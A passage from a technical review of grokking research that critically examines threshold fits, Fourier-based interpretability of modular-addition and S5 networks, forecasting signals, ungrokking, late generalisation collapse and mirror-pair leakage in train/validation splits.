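where t* is the midpoint of the rise, s is its steepness, and a and b set its lowest and highest values. The relative gap is the difference between the two midpoints divided by the training midpoint. They measure sharpness both as the slope of the test curve at its midpoint and as the steepness of the test curve divided by that of the training curve. Because the fit uses the whole curve, noise affects it less than it affects a first crossing of 99%. A poor fit also warns researchers that the curve does not have the assumed shape.

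Miller and colleagues applied the method to the linear model and to a small network that predicts parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones). They lengthened the network's delay by adding random, irrelevant bits to the inputs, a technique from *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023). In both models, the rise became less sharp by both measures as the relative gap grew.

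In the simplified linear model, going from 8% to 95% accuracy always takes about 6τ, and τ grows as ρ approaches 1. This explains why the slope falls, but not why the relative steepness falls, since both curves would have the same shape if they shared one time constant. Miller and colleagues report values of ρ from 1.003 to 1.1, where the exact test loss levels off, so their curves apparently use an approximation that omits this floor, and the linear result needs some caution.

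The parity network and the linear model may show the same trend for different reasons. Miller and colleagues suggest that in the parity network, a slow pressure towards simpler solutions takes over from the faster pressure to fit the data. They note that this explanation cannot apply to the linear model, which has no such pressure.

### Where smooth decay fails as an explanation

In the linear model without weight decay, the test loss falls at every moment, at a rate of 4η times the training loss. This smooth decay cannot account for the modular division run, in which validation loss rose until about step 100,000 before it fell. Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks this kind of rise and the special weight structures others have found in networks after grokking. They do not offer it as a general theory.

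They did look for similarities in a two-layer network that adds modulo 48. As the training set shrank from 90% to 50% of the table, the delay grew roughly as 1/(ρ − c)², with c a constant. The linear formula behaves similarly near ρ = 1. But ρ was only about 0.05 to 0.08 in these runs, and at those values the linear model predicts a delay of less than one time constant. The resemblance depends on replacing 1 with a different constant, so it is weak evidence for a common mechanism.

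Kumar and colleagues give better evidence that a threshold can explain part of what happens in modular arithmetic. In one of their runs, training accuracy became perfect at about epoch 2,000, when the training loss was about 0.06. The test loss fell below 0.06 at around epoch 3,000 to 4,000, just when the network generalised. In this run, the loss level predicts when accuracy rises, but it does not explain why the test loss took longer to fall. Kumar and colleagues propose that such networks first fit the data with nearly fixed internal features and only later learn features that suit the task.

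*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a simple model with separate stages of this kind. One input number determines the correct class but has a very small value, while hundreds of others are random. The model quickly fits the training labels using the random inputs, and the influence of the informative input grows much more slowly. In experiments with 400 examples and 360 random inputs, test accuracy could reach 95% long after training accuracy was high, even without weight decay. Here the late rise in test accuracy does reflect learning a useful feature, but the accuracy curves resemble those of models without such a stage.

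Some abrupt differences also remain when the metric changes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random starting points, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the runs formed one cluster with high accuracy and another with low accuracy. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous score, the largest loss on any symbol of the answer. Thresholding alone therefore cannot explain the clusters, though they show differences between finished runs rather than jumps within a single run.

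In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared modular addition across different moduli, much as physicists compare samples of different sizes to identify a phase transition. They measured the network's internal representations instead of its accuracy. Their statistical comparison strongly favoured a genuine transition over a smooth change, but did not determine the type of transition.

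Measuring loss instead of accuracy does not give a complete picture either. Kumar and colleagues argue that a delay in loss implies a delay in accuracy, but Ziming Liu (2026) gives a counterexample in *Grokking in loss doesn't necessarily imply grokking in accuracy*. Liu trained a small image network for 100 steps on 512 pictures of blurred spots in ten positions, with three levels of added noise. At the two lower levels, the test loss clearly fell later than the training loss. Test accuracy showed no significant delay at any level, though there was a small one at the middle level.

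Liu's example is a single short experiment on images. It refutes the general claim that accuracy lags whenever loss does, but it does not show how often loss lags without accuracy lagging too on algorithmic tasks.

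## Modular addition: what changes inside the network while validation accuracy is flat

A network can build a working procedure for modular addition while its validation accuracy is still low. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed this by working out how a trained one-layer transformer adds modulo 113 and then tracing that computation back through training. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 input pairs, using the whole training set at every step, and was tested on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but validation accuracy stayed low until about step 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

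### Addition as rotation

The network uses the circle procedure that Zhao describes. The numbers from 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle, and adding b to a means starting at a's position and turning through b's angle. For 100 + 30, the total is 130/113 of a turn, which ends at the same point as 17/113 of a turn, giving 17, the correct answer modulo 113.

The network does this on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The computation has three steps:

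1. The embedding (the learned list of values for each input symbol) supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle of the network multiplies and combines these to get the position of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

3. The output layer gives every possible answer c a score, or logit, and adds up the scores from all the circles:

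   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The last expression reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single circle would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 steps is almost a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and the answer off by 8 would score about 1.4.

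### Checking the account by removing parts

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list or table of numbers as a sum of waves. Only six frequencies were noticeably present in the embedding, and the later layers made significant use of only five. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each of those frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores across all inputs and answers.

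A close fit does not prove that the network relies on these waves, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation (an ablation) and measured the loss again. For comparison, giving all 113 answers the same probability produces a loss of 4.73.

| What remains | Loss |
|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.00000024 |
| Only the key-frequency waves in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Only the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
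| Everything in the hidden layer except those ten directions | 5.27 |

The network does worse than random guessing when the rotation is removed. Keeping only the rotation makes it do slightly better than the complete network, so the rest adds a small amount of noise. Four more networks trained from different random starting weights also used rotation, each with three or four frequencies, though the frequencies differed between networks.

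### Restricted and excluded loss

Once they knew the final procedure, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier checkpoints. For each possible answer c, the network's scores form a table with 113 rows and 113 columns, one entry for each input pair. A Fourier transform splits this table into waves, and the two progress measures differ in which waves they keep:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the constant term and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It is low when the rotation alone gives the right answers.
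- **Excluded loss** removes the key frequencies, keeps everything else, and uses only the training pairs. It is low when the network can answer its training pairs without the rotation.

Excluded loss measures memorisation because stored answers should be spread over all the frequencies. Removing five frequencies hardly affects these answers but destroys the rotation.

| Phase | Steps | Held-out loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
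|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

Training loss is also flat during circuit formation, so the ordinary accuracy and loss curves don't reveal any change. The rise in excluded loss shows that the network increasingly relies on rotation to get its training pairs right. Nanda and colleagues also computed accuracy from the key frequencies alone and found that it was higher than the network's actual accuracy during training. The network could have generalised earlier if its other components had not interfered.

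A useful procedure can exist without affecting accuracy because each answer's score is the sum of contributions from the rotation and the memorised part. On an unseen pair, the memorised part contributes more or less arbitrary amounts, and the rotation has to outweigh the largest of them for the right answer to score highest. During cleanup, weight decay removes the memorised part because the rotation achieves the same result with smaller weights (an idea known as circuit efficiency). Held-out accuracy jumps then, well after the rotation formed.

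The phases can be identified only after training, since the key frequencies come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues mention that this can be avoided by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest value. This gives similar curves, but a researcher still has to know that the network will use rotation. Nanda and colleagues also state that, even with these measures, they had no general way to predict when a network would generalise. All five runs finished memorising by about step 1,400 but generalised at different times.

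Similar phases appear in other networks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found all three phases, partly overlapping, in a network trained to combine reorderings of five objects (the group S5). He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a two-layer network without attention that added modulo 23. They tracked how concentrated each neuron's weights were on a single frequency, and found memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation.

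They found that waves of all frequencies were already growing during memorisation. The memorised solution was therefore a noisy version of the final one, and storing answers was less distinct from computing them than the names of the phases suggest. The weights also kept growing during the first stage of generalisation, whereas in the network of Nanda and colleagues they shrank throughout circuit formation, so the size of the weights does not reliably show which stage a network has reached.

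### Forecasting the rise

If the network changes before its accuracy does, researchers might be able to tell from an internal measurement that they should not stop training yet. Two papers from 2026 tested general measurements that do not require knowing the network's procedure.

The group behind the delay formula based on weight size also proposed a signal based on the network's activations. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, recorded the activations just before the output layer for 512 training pairs and measured how evenly their variation was spread over the available directions:

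H = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln d,

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i and d is the number of directions. H is 1 if the variation is spread evenly and 0 if it all lies along one direction. In ten runs of addition modulo 97, trained on 20% of the table, H fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 at the point where test accuracy reached 99%, on average at step 14,360. A quick drop in H, of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps, came before that point in all ten runs, with an average lead of 1,020 steps.

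Truong and colleagues report that H at the moment of generalisation ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 across runs. The runs above 0.609 must therefore have generalised before H reached 0.609, which contradicts their claim that H crosses this threshold before generalisation in every run.

They also fitted a formula for the time left:

steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65.

At H = 0.70, the formula predicts about 4,700 more steps before generalisation. The 95% interval for a single run is roughly ±6,000 steps, so the network might generalise almost at once or only after another 10,000 steps. The formula explains 54% of the variance in the remaining time. The paper's headline error of 4.1% applies to forecasts made immediately before generalisation, when they are of little use. The average warning of 12,370 steps is also of limited use, because it counts from when the forecast first came within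 20% of the true time, which a researcher can identify only afterwards.

The signal also gave a false alarm in a multilayer perceptron (a plain network without attention) trained on arithmetic modulo 41, where H fell from 0.76 to 0.15 but test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. Truong and colleagues suggest that such networks tend not to learn the waves the task needs. That cannot be true of all networks without attention, since He and colleagues found those waves in one. On S5, the quick drop in H came before generalisation in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to the networks generalising so soon that a 1,000-step window had little time to register a drop.

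There is some evidence that the fall in H helps cause generalisation. When Truong and colleagues mixed each example's activations with 10% of another example's during training, H fell more slowly and generalisation occurred about 5,000 steps later on average. They acknowledge that the mixing may have disturbed training in other ways.

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, used a measurement that depends on the correct answers. It groups held-out pairs by their correct answer and compares how far apart the groups are with how spread out each one is:

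ILDR = (average squared distance between group centres) / (average squared distance of examples from their own group's centre).

The rule raises a flag when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, the flag came before 95% validation accuracy every time, by 500 to 1,300 steps. The lead varied much more between tasks, though each of these rows is a single run:

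| Task | Flag | 95% validation accuracy | Lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 4,000 | 4,400 | 400 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 3,500 | 3,900 | 400 |
| Division modulo 97 | 6,200 | 9,100 | 2,900 |
| S5 | 5,400 | 20,200 | 14,800 |

The flag is therefore a poor guide to how much longer to train. In a separate test, Golwala stopped five runs 200 steps after the flag. One had reached 99.3% validation accuracy, but the other four were between 7.1% and 36.5%. A researcher could treat the flag as a reason to continue a run that early stopping would end, but not as a signal to stop.

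With 40% of the table for training, the flag came 500 steps after generalisation, and with 50% it came at the same step. Golwala's explanation is that with plenty of data the internal change and the rise in accuracy happen together. But the rule takes its baseline at step 3,000, and those networks generalised at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so the rule could not have given useful warning.

The flag's false-alarm rate is unknown because every run with unaltered training settings went on to generalise. When Golwala cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value as the flag appeared, two of three networks failed to generalise by step 20,000, so the flag does not guarantee generalisation. Both papers study only small networks on modular arithmetic and S5, and neither signal has been tested on other kinds of task.

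### Learning that continues after the rise

A network can keep changing after it reaches high validation accuracy. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026), who also co-wrote the entropy study, examined the practice of describing a network's solution from a single checkpoint taken when it generalises. The audit measured the effective rank of the embedding, roughly the number of independent directions it uses. At that checkpoint, the effective rank was three to five times its final value in small multilayer perceptrons and 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value in a transformer.

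Comparing networks by effective rank when accuracy rises can wrongly suggest that their solutions are equally complex. Truong trained perceptrons while keeping the overall size of their weights fixed. Two neighbouring settings had almost the same effective rank when accuracy rose, about 46 and 48. With further training, one fell to about 12, while the other, which had generalised only partially, stayed at about 42.

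In the perceptrons, the embedding took at least 10,000 more steps to settle. The delay depended on the network's design. In a transformer without layer normalisation (a step that rescales activations to a standard size), 87% of the fall in effective rank had happened by the time the network generalised. Adding only layer normalisation reduced this to 25%.

In some of the perceptrons, the effective rank levelled off after generalisation and then fell again much later, while the overall size of the weights roughly doubled. Truong therefore treats a measurement as final only after checking that it has stopped changing. Other internal quantities settle earlier. In work by Sivasankar that Truong cites, a measure of Fourier structure reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before accuracy rose. When learning appears to have happened can therefore depend on which quantity researchers measure.

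### Clock and pizza

Two networks can also solve the same task in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found two procedures that both place the numbers on circles. The "clock" is the rotation described above. It has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The "pizza" takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions instead:

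midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of that line depends only on a + b. The network works out which line the midpoint is on, much like finding the slice of a pizza that a topping lies on. The distance from the centre depends on a − b, so the two procedures give the possible answer c different scores:

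clock: cos(w(a + b − c)),

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the same for every c, so it does not change which answer has the highest score unless it is zero. It is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs get very weak scores. Several circles compensate for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues found that a pizza network was 32.8% accurate when they kept only one circle and 91.4% accurate when they kept three. A clock network with three circles was 100% accurate.

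The scores behind a network's answers show which procedure it uses, but the complete network's accuracy does not. On each circle of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. This ratio, which is near 0 if the score depends only on the difference, was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

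These two networks differed mainly in that the pizza network's attention was fixed, so it could not use attention to multiply its inputs. When Zhong and colleagues varied the width and the strength of attention, networks switched sharply between the two procedures. Some networks used neither procedure and arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves.

The two-layer networks of He and colleagues have a weakness like the pizza algorithm's. He and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version with every frequency equally represented, the scores have a main peak at x + y and two peaks half as high at 2x and 2y. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the main peak is at 8 and the smaller ones are at 6 and 10. The correct answer always has the highest score, so accuracy doesn't reveal the smaller peaks.

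### Three explanations of the same networks

For networks trained on S5, researchers have disagreed about what a single kind of network computes. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that it assigns a matrix (a square grid of numbers) to each reordering, multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. In symbols, with ρ(a) as the matrix for a, the score of answer c is

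trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹),

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. It is largest when c is the correct combination of a and b. Rotation modulo 113 is a special case in which each matrix describes a turn of a circle and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)).

Their evidence resembled that of Nanda and colleagues. In the main network, two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Removing both from the scores raised the loss to 7.60, above the 4.79 expected from guessing evenly among 120 answers. Over 50 runs, networks differed in which sets of matrices they used and how many.

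In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up but came to a different conclusion. They found that neurons respond to cosets, which are sets of reorderings with a shared property. In the simplest case, a neuron's two inputs cancel exactly when the combined reordering puts a particular object in a particular position. Five objects and five positions give 25 such tests, which together identify the answer. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case with single numbers in place of matrices.

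The disagreement persisted because much of the evidence fits both explanations. Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets also produces scores that correlate with the traces, so the correlation Chughtai and colleagues measured does not distinguish between the two explanations. An intervention gave better evidence. The networks' neurons output zero for any negative input. If a neuron detects whether its two inputs cancel, replacing this rule with the absolute value should make it work better, because it would respond to any failure to cancel, positive or negative. Over 128 networks, accuracy after the change was 100% and the average loss fell from about 0.000002 to almost zero, which the matrix explanation does not predict.

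*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argues that both teams missed part of the structure. In this account, the networks store a small set of vectors, and the matrices of Chughtai and colleagues only rearrange them. For the most familiar set of matrices on S5, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and reordering the five objects that S5 permutes reorders the vectors in the same way. This connects the matrices to the tests of position that Stander and colleagues found.

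Wu and colleagues tested the account by turning it into a program that reads a network's weights and proves a minimum accuracy. The program never overstates a network's accuracy, but it proves little or nothing if the account is wrong for that network. The program ran three times as fast as checking all 14,400 input pairs, and it proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the S5 networks they trained. They could not prove a useful minimum using only the two earlier explanations. For the remaining 55%, either the new account is incomplete or the program's error estimates are too conservative.

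## Modular addition trained further: high test accuracy that falls again

A network that has learned modular addition can lose much of its test accuracy with further training, while its training accuracy stays at 100%. Researchers have seen this happen after they removed most of the training examples, as a theory of grokking had predicted. They have also seen it when they kept training on the same examples, and the cause in that case is still uncertain.

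### Efficiency and the critical dataset size

The theory builds on circuit efficiency, the idea behind the cleanup phase in the network of Nanda and colleagues. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, compare two kinds of circuit, meaning a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into scores. A memorising circuit stores the training answers, and a generalising circuit computes the rule. Either can fit every training example. With weight decay λ, training reduces the sum of two terms:

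total loss = cross-entropy loss + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights).

Raising the score of the right answer lowers the first term but requires larger weights, which raise the second term. Training settles where the two effects balance, so a circuit that produces high scores from small weights ends up stronger. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit efficient.

A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because every new example is one more answer to store. A generalising circuit already answers the new example correctly and does not need to change. In an invented example, suppose that the generalising circuit always needs squared weights that add up to 900, while the memorising circuit needs 1 for each of D training examples to produce equally high scores. The penalties are then

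generalising: 450λ, memorising: λD/2.

Memorising has a smaller penalty than generalising until the dataset reaches 900 examples, the critical dataset size, above which the order reverses. Both penalties contain the weight decay coefficient λ, so changing λ does not move this crossover, though it can change how long training takes.

For generalisation to be delayed, the generalising circuit must be more efficient than the memorising one and also form more slowly. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation that replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables and trained only the strength of each. Test loss fell late when the generalising table was more efficient but slower to strengthen. It never fell when that table was less efficient, and it fell at once when both tables strengthened at the same speed. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but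 it does not show that real networks meet them.

Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113. Some were trained on random labels, so they could only memorise. Others had large training sets, and more than 95% of the size of their scores came from rotation. With more training examples, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, but the generalising ones did not. Efficiency also varied a good deal between random starting points, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

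### Ungrokking: taking examples away

If the theory is right, cutting the training set below the critical size should make a network that has generalised go back to memorising. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They first trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on subsets of seven sizes, between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten random starts for each size. Training accuracy stayed at 100%. Test accuracy fell to near zero on the smallest subsets, and some runs on subsets of about 800 to 1,000 pairs ended at around 70%. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy, as the theory predicts.

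The networks had just trained on every pair, including those that later served as test data, so the test accuracy of 100% at the start of these runs is not evidence of generalisation. The evidence that they were computing sums is that they produced their scores almost entirely by rotation.

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Removing training examples is enough to cause ungrokking, without adding any new material. Varma and colleagues also tested for ungrokking on nine other tasks, including other modular operations and composing permutations. Test accuracy fell in many cases, often to nearly zero.

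### Semi-grokking and the doubts about a single critical size

Near the critical size, neither circuit has a clear advantage. In theory, one circuit could take over completely, or the network could end up with a mixture of the two and a middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues call the second outcome semi-grokking. They looked for it in 200 runs from random starting weights, with training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six runs clearly ended with partial generalisation, including one with a test accuracy of 83%.

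Many other runs stayed at a middling test accuracy for a long time before generalising fully. One run with 1,532 training pairs reached about 55% at epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million epochs, and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect training had produced a more efficient generalising circuit, but they did not confirm this. They also expect some of the runs they counted as semi-grokking would have generalised fully with more training.

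They called the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept" because of their results. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 training pairs, while networks that had already generalised kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. Keeping the ability to generalise therefore took less data than acquiring it. If the critical size depended only on the task and the type of network, the two dataset sizes should be similar. The networks that had already generalised also ended with a lower training loss than networks trained from scratch on the same data, so training from scratch had not found the best solution available.

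The theory also depends on weight decay, but the million-step division run generalised without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that ordinary training also tends towards efficient solutions without weight decay, though they did not test this.

### Late collapse on the original data

Test accuracy can also fall when the training set stays the same. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, first reported this for a three-layer network that classified handwritten digits, which is not an algorithmic task. They trained it on 1,000 images for 10 million steps without weight decay, after multiplying the usual starting weights by eight to encourage grokking. Training accuracy levelled off between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Test accuracy peaked at about step 1 million and had fallen to about 50% by step 10 million. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell only slightly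 from its peak and then stayed level for a long time.

Prakash and Martin call this late collapse "anti-grokking", a name that Tian and colleagues use for something else. The collapse differs from ungrokking because no examples are removed, and the digit network was also trained without weight decay. The theory of Varma and colleagues therefore does not predict it.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, found the same pattern in a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113. Average test accuracy fell from 97%, once the network had generalised, to 68% after the collapse, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The lower figure is still far above the 0.9% expected from guessing, although their abstract describes a collapse "back to chance". They compared weight decay settings only for the digit network and do not give the setting for the addition run,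 so their work does not show how weight decay affects the collapse in addition.

In a third case, Prakash and Martin (2026, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*) trained a GPT-2-style transformer to combine pairs of facts. For example, given that Beth is Ann's mother and that Carr employs Beth, the network had to identify who employs Ann's mother. The network learned to answer unseen combinations and later lost a substantial part of that ability. The published curves for addition and for this task each average only two runs.

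Late collapse is not confined to one group's experiments. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained a four-layer transformer on half the table for addition modulo 97, for 20,000 epochs. In the run that Verma examined most closely, test accuracy fell to 46%. A set of 20 runs shows how often networks kept their ability to generalise:

| Weight decay | Runs that still generalised at epoch 20,000 |
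|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 |
| 1.0 | 3 of 5 |
| 2.0 | 4 of 5 |

Weight decay limited the collapse in the digit network but did not reliably prevent one in these modular addition runs. Five runs per setting are too few to tell whether stronger weight decay makes a collapse more likely.

### A disputed explanation

The observed fall in accuracy is separate from Prakash and Martin's explanation, which relies on WeightWatcher, a diagnostic tool that Martin developed. The tool examines a network's weights without using any data. It shuffles the weights within each layer and calculates the eigenvalues of the matrix WᵀW/N, where W is the shuffled layer and N the length of its longer side. These eigenvalues measure how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. For large layers of random weights with variance σ², they should not exceed about

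σ² (1 + 1/√Q)²,

where Q is the longer side divided by the shorter one. In the first layer of the digit network, which has 784 × 200 weights, the limit is about 2.3σ². Prakash and Martin call an eigenvalue well above the limit a "correlation trap" and propose that harmful traps cause the collapse.

In the addition network, they found no traps before or during successful generalisation, and three to seven in every layer after the collapse. It is less clear when traps appear in the digit network. For the run without weight decay, the 2025 paper lists one trap in each of two layers at peak test accuracy, while the first 2026 paper lists none.

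The best evidence that traps do harm comes from the later 2026 paper, in which Prakash and Martin continued training a collapsed network while removing its traps. Test accuracy rose from 50.33% to 64.46%, compared with 50.75% after ordinary further training. Removing the largest weights instead raised it to 58.92%, about 60% of the improvement from removing traps, so much of the benefit does not depend on identifying traps. They also report that some traps have no effect and others help the network.

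Very large weights may explain some of the traps. Prakash and Martin prove that a single large enough weight can create a trap. When they set the largest weights in a collapsed network to zero, the average number of traps fell from 38.2 to 22.8.

Prakash and Martin's second signal is weaker. It is an exponent, α, that WeightWatcher fits to the distribution of the largest eigenvalues before shuffling, and its ideal value in theory is 2. After the collapse, the average α was 1.1 in the digit network but 3.9 in the addition network, and they treat both as signs of collapse. In Verma's collapsed run, α had already dropped to 1.39 by epoch 500, as the network began to generalise, and it stayed at about 1.5 or below from then on. A value below 2 therefore did not distinguish the collapsed network from the successful one. This counts against α as a warning sign but does not test the traps.

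Prakash and Martin also analysed the addition network with a Fourier transform, which does not depend on WeightWatcher. They compared one checkpoint from each period. The last column adds up their figures for the three frequencies that the network used for rotation:

| Checkpoint | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Share of the embedding at the rotation frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generalising | 100% | 13% | 28% |
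| Generalised | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| After the collapse | 100% | 60% | 12% |

The collapsed network kept some features of the generalised one instead of returning to its earlier state. The same three frequencies still dominated the average pattern in its scores, with far more power than before, although its embedding had spread over many other frequencies. Its attention also treated the first and second numbers in almost the same way, as it had after generalising but not before. These measurements suggest that the network kept part of the rotation and that something else interfered with it, but they do not explain why the interference developed.

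### Temporary success on unseen tasks

A network can also lose the ability to solve new tasks. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on many tasks of the form

z = ax + by modulo 29,

where each task has its own values of a and b. There are 841 such tasks. The network does not receive a and b, only up to 32 solved examples in its input. If these include (1, 0) giving 2 and (0, 1) giving 3, then (4, 5) must give 4 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 23. A network could find this answer by recognising a task from training or by combining the examples, but only combining them works for a new task.

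He and colleagues held out whole tasks and tested the networks on them during 200,000 training steps. In a transformer with six blocks (layers of attention and further processing) and 256 training tasks, accuracy on unseen tasks rose and then fell. With 512 training tasks, it stayed high. Accuracy could also rise and then fall in four-block networks, but more tasks or more examples per task kept it high. They found no such fall in two-block networks, though these were worse at combining examples.

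He and colleagues think a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit competed, and the memorising one eventually became dominant. This resembles the theory of Varma and colleagues, but with the order reversed. For efficiency to explain the fall in accuracy, memorising 256 tasks would have to require smaller weights than working out a and b, and take longer to learn. He and colleagues did not measure either circuit's efficiency. They used a weight decay of 2, so strong weight decay did not prevent the fall in accuracy here either.

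Because the high accuracy on unseen tasks was temporary, He and colleagues used early stopping when they mapped which settings led to generalisation. Researchers have to monitor accuracy on unseen tasks to detect such a peak, since accuracy on the training tasks may not fall at the same time.

### Interpreting a single checkpoint

Suppose a researcher has one checkpoint of an addition network, with 100% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy. The network may be about to generalise fully, like the run of Varma and colleagues that spent 10 million epochs at about 55%. It may also have generalised already and then collapsed, like the 60% checkpoint of Prakash and Martin. The researcher should continue training in the first case and go back to an earlier checkpoint in the second, but can't tell from the two accuracies which case applies.

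Recording test accuracy throughout a run would show whether it had been higher earlier, but not whether a network that generalises well now will collapse later. Verma tried to predict how runs would end from measurements at epoch 1,000, including test accuracy, the size of the weights and the similarity of the attention patterns. A classifier trained on 998 runs scored about 0.80 on 50 new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was below the 0.85 that Verma had set as the minimum for calling the measurements predictive.

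Saving the checkpoint with the best validation score protects against a late collapse, however long training continues. In the digit run, this would keep a network from around step 1 million, whereas saving only the final weights would keep one with about 50% test accuracy. With the best checkpoint saved, a long patience uses more computing time but does not risk losing the best network. A short patience can end training too soon, as researchers have found with sentence parsing.

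## Mirror pairs in modular addition: how the split decides what validation accuracy means

A random split of an addition table puts many of the validation examples into the training set with the two numbers swapped. The examples (a, b) and (b, a) form a mirror pair, and they have the same answer because a + b = b + a. If 12 + 30 is a training example and 30 + 12 is a validation example, a network can get the second right by recalling the answer to the first, without adding.

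### Counting the mirrors

The table for addition modulo 97 has 9,409 ordered pairs. In 97 of them the two numbers are equal, so there is no mirror. The other 9,312 form 4,656 mirror pairs, which makes 4,753 separate facts in all. When half the table goes to training at random, the mirror pairs divide roughly as follows:

- both members in training: 1,164 mirror pairs;
- both members held out: 1,164 mirror pairs;
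- one member on each side: 2,328 mirror pairs.

About 2,328 of the 4,704 validation examples, or 49.5%, therefore have their mirror in the training set. A lookup table could store the training answers, try the reversed pair when it has no entry for the original, and guess when it has neither. It would get those 2,328 right and about 24 of the rest by chance, for a validation accuracy of 50%. Although it cannot add, its accuracy gap would be 50 points, compared with 99 for a lookup table that ignores mirrors.

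This score grows with the training set, because the chance that a held-out pair has its mirror in the training set is about equal to the fraction of all pairs used for training. In the table below, an entry counts as covered if it or its mirror is in the training set.

| Share of the table for training | Validation accuracy of the lookup table with mirrors | Share of the table covered |
|---|---|---|
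| 20% | 21% | 36% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 79% | 96% |
| 95% | 94% | over 99% |

With 95% of the addition table used for training, the lookup table would pass the 90% threshold that Liu and colleagues use for generalisation. This problem doesn't arise in their own addition runs, because they count i + j and j + i as one example.

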